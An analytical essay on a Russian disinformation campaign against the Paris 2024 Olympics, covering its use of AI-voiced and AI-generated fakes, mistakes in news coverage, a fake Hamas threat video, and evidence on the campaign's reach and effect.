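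### Three names for one operation

The three names first referred to different parts of the same activity. Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists who track bots, worked with the news agency AFP to expose the replies on X in January 2024, and called the operation Matryoshka after Russian nesting dolls. Atanasova and colleagues chose "Overload" because they had also found the emails and the Telegram network. Microsoft's June report uses neither name.

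Recorded Future (2024), a security company, treats the three as one operation, as does the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, in *Stolen voices*. The footnotes to Microsoft's report are good evidence that they are right. For three of the report's four videos, the footnotes lead to Telegram channels that VIGINUM associates with Matryoshka. For the fourth, they lead to an X account that Atanasova and colleagues had found separately. The account's original owner opened it in 2012 and stopped posting in 2014. Someone took it over nine years later, used it in November 2023 to promote a fake to journalists, and posted the CIA video from it in February 2024.

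The investigations were not wholly independent. A VIGINUM team leader reviewed the Overload report before publication, and VIGINUM's report cites it. But a detail as specific as a shared hijacked account would be hard to explain if Microsoft were tracking a different operation.

The fake Cruise documentary fits the pattern less well. It came out in June 2023, before the earliest activity that either VIGINUM or CheckFirst describes. It was long and in English, and had its own website and Telegram channel, whereas the later clips run for two minutes at most and usually appear on channels that already have an audience. The strongest link between the film and the clips is the fake bedbug story of October 2023, which advertised the film with fake screenshots of French news sites. Matryoshka regularly produced such screenshots, and VIGINUM lists one from the same week attributed to the newspaper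 *La Montagne*. Bedbugs remained a favourite subject of the operation into 2024. These similarities make Microsoft's attribution of the film plausible, but whoever promoted the film could have copied both the format and the joke, and only Microsoft has claimed to trace the film to the group.

### AI before and after the Games

The early fakes needed very little AI. According to Atanasova and colleagues, the makers patched together old YouTube footage and stock video and added subtitles and royalty-free music. In a few clips they forgot to remove the watermark of Wibbitz, a free video editor. One fake was a real Deutsche Welle report on farmers' protests with a few false screenshots inserted. The clearest use of AI was in the profile pictures of the accounts that spread the fakes. VIGINUM's examples of AI-made content about the Games were a Mandarin video calling the Seine filthy and pictures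 from pro-Iranian accounts that showed Israeli athletes attacking Palestinians. VIGINUM did not mention any AI in Matryoshka's videos.

Microsoft predicted in June 2024 that Russian groups would use more generative AI, and this happened soon after the Games. In *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert reports for WIRED on a 2025 study by CheckFirst and Reset Tech, which found 587 separate items between September 2024 and May 2025, up from 230 between July 2023 and June 2024. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367, and most of the newer items involved AI. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the 2025 study, puts the later total at nearly 600 items and adds that the fakes used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

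The comparison somewhat overstates the growth. The 2024 report counted more than 250 items in nine months, so the baseline of 230 for a full year is surprisingly low, perhaps because the researchers later removed duplicates. Monthly output rose about two- to fourfold, depending on the baseline. Some of the increase may also reflect better collection, since the researchers had more sources by 2025.

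AI changed the content as well as the quantity. One video from February 2025 used footage of a University of Montpellier lecturer talking about a prize, but replaced her words with a cloned voice urging Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* lists AI-generated voiceovers among the signs its analysts use to recognise the operation. The 2025 study also traced several images of supposed Muslim rioters to Flux AI, a commercial image generator. A detection tool put the likelihood at 99%, and the researchers could produce close imitations with the same generator and saw no sign of custom software.

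Debunk.org, one of the organisations that received the emails, analysed 339 of them in *AI-powered propaganda* and found that more than half of the visual material was "altered or AI-generated". A hand-edited photograph would count as altered, so the share made with AI could be much smaller.

AI does not explain all of the expansion. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), an update issued before the US presidential election, estimated that the operation sent around 71,000 emails between January and September 2024, with a marked increase during the Paris Games. Gilbert reports up to 170,000 between September 2024 and the 2025 study, more than twice as many per month, and the researchers say that AI did not write those emails. The operators were evidently putting more effort into the whole campaign, and AI made the pictures and videos easier to produce.

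*Cheap Tricks*, a study by the social network analysis company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of several influence operations, including Overload and Doppelganger, but that the quality of their content stayed low. Poor quality may matter little to an operation that emails its own fakes to fact-checkers.

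## How the press reported the findings and whether the campaign had any effect

Microsoft released its report on a Sunday with a blog post by Watts summarising it. By Tuesday, general newspapers, wire services and the technology press had covered the findings, and many reporters quoted the post. The outlets differed mainly in how prominently they featured Tom Cruise. Bloomberg Law's *Russian Bots Use Fake Tom Cruise for Olympic Disinformation* (2024) put him in the headline, as did Fortune, which ran the same story by Stone and Zuidijk. Axios' *Russian misinformation campaign targets Paris Olympics, report says* and The Moscow Times' *Russia Ramps up Disinformation War Ahead of Paris Games* (2024), an AFP story, led instead with the attacks on the IOC and the attempt to spread fear of terrorism. Stars and Stripes (2024) mentioned the Cruise film only about halfway through.

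Microsoft itself encouraged the interest in AI. Its report opens with the film and has a section called "Old world tactics meet the age of AI", and Watts's post mentions AI in its first paragraph. A reporter reading quickly could easily have concluded that AI had produced most of the campaign, although the film's narration was the only material Microsoft definitely identified as AI-generated.

### Errors in the coverage

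CyberScoop's headline, *Fake Tom Cruise warns of violence at Paris Olympics*, is wrong about the film. The imitation Cruise attacks the IOC's leaders, and the warnings of violence came from other fakes. The article itself distinguishes them, so the mistake probably arose when someone condensed both findings into the headline. Stone and Zuidijk's opening sentence has a milder version of the problem. It describes a propaganda effort using AI "as part of a vast operation" to suggest that violence is likely, which could lead readers to think that AI had made the terrorism videos.

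Gizmodo wrongly tied the film to both Storm-1679 and Storm-1099. Helm, in *Tom Cruise Olympics Has Fallen Causing Frenzy Thanks To Russia*, made the same mistake and also mentioned the "ta-dum" sound and the four nine-minute episodes, so he may well have taken the error from Gizmodo. The mistake is easy to make because Microsoft's report names both groups just before discussing the film. Axios attributed the film correctly but blamed Storm-1679 for impersonating militants, although Microsoft had said it could not attribute the Grey Wolves video to anyone.

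Several articles described more of the campaign as AI-made than Microsoft had. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian disinformation group targets the Paris Olympics* calls the Cameo clips "AI-edited". Microsoft called them "deceptively edited", and the edits it had described in December 2023 were emojis, logos and links. SC Media's *Upcoming Olympics subjected to Russian disinformation campaign* refers to "deepfakes of Tom Cruise". The term is defensible for a cloned voice, but many readers will take it to mean a synthetic face. Detector Media's *Disinformation campaigns through which Russia is trying to discredit the Olympics* applies "deepfake" to the France 24 and CIA videos, a label with no basis in Microsoft's report.

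Others, such as TechRadar's *Microsoft reveals major Russian cyber threats that looked to target Paris Olympics* and Dark Reading's *Russia Aims Cyber Operations at Summer Olympics* (2024), presented the campaign as a matter of computer security, although Dark Reading's first sentence correctly refers to "online influence operations". Cyberattacks break into computers or disable them, but making a false news clip requires no access to anyone's system. Microsoft is partly responsible for the confusion, since it borrows terms such as "threat actor" from computer security and listed the hacks of 2016 and 2018 as precedents. But TechRadar also called the groups "state-sponsored", a stronger claim than Microsoft's "Russia-affiliated".

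The "bots" in Bloomberg's coverage were mostly a prediction by Microsoft, which expected Russian groups to move towards automated accounts. The Grey Wolves video was the only item Microsoft said such accounts had amplified.

Most of these errors made the campaign look more technically advanced or more dangerous than Microsoft had said. AFP instead understated Microsoft's finding, writing that Microsoft "suspected" Russian groups of circulating the graffiti pictures, when Microsoft had linked the accounts that posted them to Storm-1679. Watts also went further than the report in his own post, which states that the graffiti was digitally generated. The report says it "likely" was.

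### Coverage that kept proportion

The New York Times story, which Deccan Herald also ran, was the most careful about who was responsible. It said that few specifics about Storm-1679 were known and quoted Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, whose name the forgers had used. Higgins thought Storm-1679 could be a pro-Russian blogger with too much imagination or "Prigozhin 2.0", a reference to the late owner of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election. The story described most of the fake intelligence-agency videos as relatively simple. It is less reliable on dates. It says the group turned to the Olympics after Macron publicly considered sending troops to Ukraine, but he did that in February 2024, eight months after the film came out.

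Stone and Zuidijk also wrote that such posts usually attract little attention and that their effect on public opinion was an open question. But the same article quoted Dale Buckner, the head of a private security company, who called the danger "the number one security threat to the Games". The article disclosed that his company was going to work in Paris, which gave him a commercial reason to take the threat seriously.

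The IOC did not immediately respond to Axios or Bloomberg in June. When a reporter asked its spokesman, Mark Adams, about the film on 20 July, he said, "Clearly there is a campaign of some sort going on," according to The Moscow Times. He called such attacks something the IOC had to live with in a divided world. In the quoted remarks, he did not mention Russia or claim that the campaign had done any damage.

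### The audience for the film and the videos

Microsoft's report had no viewing figures, so the first reporters could not say how many people had seen the fakes. Shortly before the Games, Watts told RFE/RL that the film's promoters had tried to get people to watch it, mostly through Telegram channels, but "it never took off". He said this was partly because the Netflix logo had made the film easy to remove.

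Watts gave no numbers either, but his judgement deserves some weight because he had just published a warning about the campaign and had no obvious reason to play down the warning's main example. McAfee's figure of 150,000 viewers is for the sequel, and it is uncertain for the reasons given earlier.

Microsoft estimated that Storm-1679 was making three to eight of the shorter videos a week. These seem to have circulated only briefly. Watts told the New York Times that the group's posts normally circulated on Telegram for a day or two and then disappeared, usually without reaching other platforms.

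The broadest assessment comes from VIGINUM, which identified 43 operations against the Games between April 2023 and 8 September 2024. Not all of them were Russian. Pro-Azerbaijani actors ran one of the two campaigns that VIGINUM considered planned and coordinated, and other operations involved pro-Iranian accounts or Chinese-speaking influencers. Most of the 43 were opportunistic. VIGINUM judged that most had also stayed within the small circles of accounts that first posted and shared the material, and had difficulty gaining enough visibility to affect the Games.

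VIGINUM's mandate is the French-language debate online, so its judgement is weak evidence about English speakers, Storm-1679's main audience until the spring of 2024. Some operations found large audiences elsewhere. Influencers on X received more than seven million views for posts, all in English, that compared the opening ceremony unfavourably with Beijing's in 2008. VIGINUM also warns that years of divisive material could deepen existing splits in French society even if no single operation has a visible effect. A study ending with the Games could not test this.

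A fake France 24 clip claimed that buyers had returned 24% of Olympic tickets for fear of terrorism. The organisers announced record sales of about 9.5 million Olympic tickets, 24% of which would be about 2.3 million. Some nervous buyers may have given up seats that others then bought, but the sales figures are hard to reconcile with spectators withdrawing in large numbers, and no evidence has emerged that they did.

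Television audiences are weaker evidence, because someone too frightened to travel to Paris might well have watched at home. VIGINUM notes that the American network NBC reported 41.5 million viewers on the day of the opening ceremony, almost twice its figure for Tokyo.

Even if a survey had shown that visitors were afraid, it would have been hard to tell how much of their fear came from false videos. People also had real reasons to worry. France had raised its terrorism alert after an Islamic State attack in Moscow in March 2024, and there had been threats against football matches in Paris.

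### The fake Hamas video

One fake video spread beyond the campaign's usual audience. On 21 July 2024, five days before the opening ceremony, an account on X posted a video of a man in black fatigues with a keffiyeh over his face. Speaking Arabic, he accused France of supporting Israel, promised "rivers of blood" in the streets of Paris and held up a mannequin's head covered in fake blood. The New Arab's *Fake Hamas Olympics threat video linked to 'Russian disinformation', says Microsoft* (2024) reports that a Hamas official, Izzat al-Risheq, denied that the group had made it.

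Microsoft told NBC News that the video probably came from Storm-1516, a group connected to the Internet Research Agency. Microsoft blames a different group for the Cruise film. It based the attribution to Storm-1516 on the video's resemblance to the group's earlier work, including a video from the previous October in which masked men posing as Hamas thanked Zelensky for weapons. Arabic speakers doubted that the man in the later video was Palestinian because of his pronunciation, and VIGINUM found his Arabic correct but his intonation faulty.

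The video spread because people with large followings shared it. Michigan Public (2024) describes this as Storm-1516's usual method: the group stages a video, then hides its origin by spreading it through influencers and sham news outlets. DFRLab found that a post by Aussie Cossack, a pro-Russian propagandist, had passed 25 million views. The account had just over 60,000 followers, so nearly all of those views must have come from non-followers, through X's recommendations and other people's reposts. A post by Chay Bowes, a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT, had almost three million. African news sites also published articles about the video, and VIGINUM thinks someone may have paid for them. VIGINUM found that reposts by well-known French figures did more than anything else to bring foreign operations to public attention, and cites this video as an example.

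Another video got far more views from one distributor than from another. Before the Games, a two-minute music clip in the style of the Russian band Little Big showed a fake Macron planting doping substances on athletes and a fake mayor of Paris shooting at migrants. It mixed AI-generated material with studio footage of real actors. According to DFRLab, Aussie Cossack's post of the clip had 6.6 million views. The Doppelganger posts of it that the security company HarfangLab identified had 13,000 views and more than 4,000 reposts, about one repost for every three views, which suggests that automated accounts did much of the reposting. Because the content was identical, the difference in views must come mainly from who posted it and how X treated the posts.

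X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past, and it can count the same person more than once. The 25 million views therefore don't show how many people believed Hamas was about to attack Paris. Aussie Cossack's post had about 4,500 reshares, roughly one for every 5,500 views, and some of the reshares may have come from people mocking it.

DFRLab also counted 71,000 posts on X that mentioned Hamas, Paris and the Olympics together in the week to 26 July. But the number peaked on 23 July, the day Microsoft linked the video to Russia, so some of those posts were probably about the fake being exposed. Others promoted a theory that Israel had made the video as cover for an attack of its own. The video got attention and caused confusion, but nobody has published evidence of how many people it convinced or whether any of them stayed away from the Games.

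### Whether AI made the fakes more persuasive

Neither VIGINUM nor DFRLab describes any use of AI in the Hamas video, which needed little more than an actor, a costume and a mannequin. This fits MTAC's findings from three months earlier, in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). The team reported that the generative AI material it had logged from Russia, China and Iran rarely spread widely and had deceived an audience in only a few cases. Simple forgeries that put a stolen media logo on a false news story got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed.

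MTAC also concluded that fake audio influenced audiences more than fake video. Training recordings are easier to find, a believable voice takes less computing power, and listeners cannot check for odd facial movements. Adding a little AI-generated material to real footage worked better than generating the whole video. Fakes were more convincing when people encountered them in private, such as on a phone call, when the news was frightening or changing quickly, and when the audience did not know the imitated person well.

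The Cruise film's one advantage by these standards was that it used AI for sound rather than pictures. It did poorly on the others, because Cruise's voice is among the best known in the world, the film was on public channels where viewers could discuss it with each other, and corruption in sports administration is not an emergency. The Hamas video, by contrast, had an unknown speaker and appeared days before a heavily guarded event.

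MTAC's conclusions rest on the informed judgement of a team that sees a great deal of this material, not on experiments. The report does not include the number of cases, viewing figures or a method for telling whether a fake had deceived anyone. The comparison of logos with synthetic video also concerns views and shares, which, as with the Hamas video, do not show whether people believed what they saw.

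Watts was more dismissive soon after the Games. In Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, he said that all the Russian actors his team had seen tried deepfakes and then went back to "bread and butter, small video manipulations". He thought that audiences had been very good at detecting fakes of famous people, and that the most overlooked use of language models was writing more material in foreign languages.

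His description of Russian practice soon went out of date, because by spring 2025 most of Operation Overload's new material involved AI. The extra output does not seem to have attracted a matching audience. ISD studied about 300 of the operation's accounts on X, TikTok and Bluesky from April to June 2025. X had removed 73% of the posts in the sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and the other two platforms had removed more than 90%. Among the posts that remained, ISD found no notable engagement from real users. One bot network on X made all its reposts of an item within the same minute, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views. Bluesky posts averaged less than one like.

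Exceptions included a TikTok account that posed as a Euronews journalist and drew nearly 300,000 views. ISD also left out Telegram and could not check engagement on posts that platforms had already deleted. Its findings do not apply directly to Paris, because X was removing far less of the operation's material as recently as early 2025. They are better evidence that making more fakes with AI does not by itself attract an audience.

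Euronews (2026) found false reports published under its name about the next Olympics, the Winter Games in Milan and Cortina. Some had manipulated voiceovers, and the reports had thousands of views on Telegram and X. Antibot4Navalny recorded roughly 60 posts about those Games, compared with 190 about Paris. Euronews also reported that some of the new videos referred to incidents at the Paris Games that had never happened. The forgers evidently still found the old stories useful, but they could have reused them without evidence that anyone had believed them.

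### Whether exposure helps the forgers

If most fakes disappear within days, they may reach their largest audience when a journalist or fact-checker exposes them. Watts made this argument to the New York Times, saying that when an account with a large following checked one of Storm-1679's fakes, the fake got "far more views" and reached new audiences. VIGINUM found that some public debunking during the Olympic period gave newly published material visibility it would probably not have gained otherwise. The operators who write to fact-checkers seem to be counting on this.

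VIGINUM therefore recommends estimating the risk before publicising a fake, especially the chance that it will spread beyond its first online communities and affect events offline. ISD is stricter about Operation Overload, recommending that researchers and reporters keep monitoring it but write about it only if real users start to engage, the tactics change, or a large dataset reveals patterns that would help platforms and users recognise the fakes.

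Watts nevertheless defended his team's decision to publish, telling RFE/RL that the purpose was "just to make people aware" that alarming material linked to these groups could be disinformation designed to scare them. Such videos are less frightening to viewers who already know why they are made. According to Detector Media's paraphrase, Higgins accepted that fact-checks might spread the material further but thought this did little to help the propagandists. VIGINUM also credits the media and civil society with helping to keep most operations small.

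These positions are more compatible than they seem, because warning people about a method is different from publicising a particular fake. Telling people that forgers use news channels' logos prepares them for future fakes without showing them an existing one. Once millions have seen a fake, as with the Hamas video, a correction adds little to its reach and can help many people. Deciding whether to correct a fake is harder when hardly anyone has seen it. No study has measured whether Microsoft's warning made anyone less afraid, so Watts's defence is plausible but untested.

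Microsoft's report explained the campaign's method, but it also reproduced stills from the fakes and revived interest in a film that by Watts's account had already failed. Gizmodo noticed the renewed attention and posted a minute of the film with its article. Microsoft altered the addresses of Doppelganger's cloned sites so that readers could not click through to them, but it gave the Telegram and X addresses of the four fake videos in full. Those addresses could have brought the videos a few more viewers, though they also helped to show that Storm-1679 and Matryoshka are the same operation.
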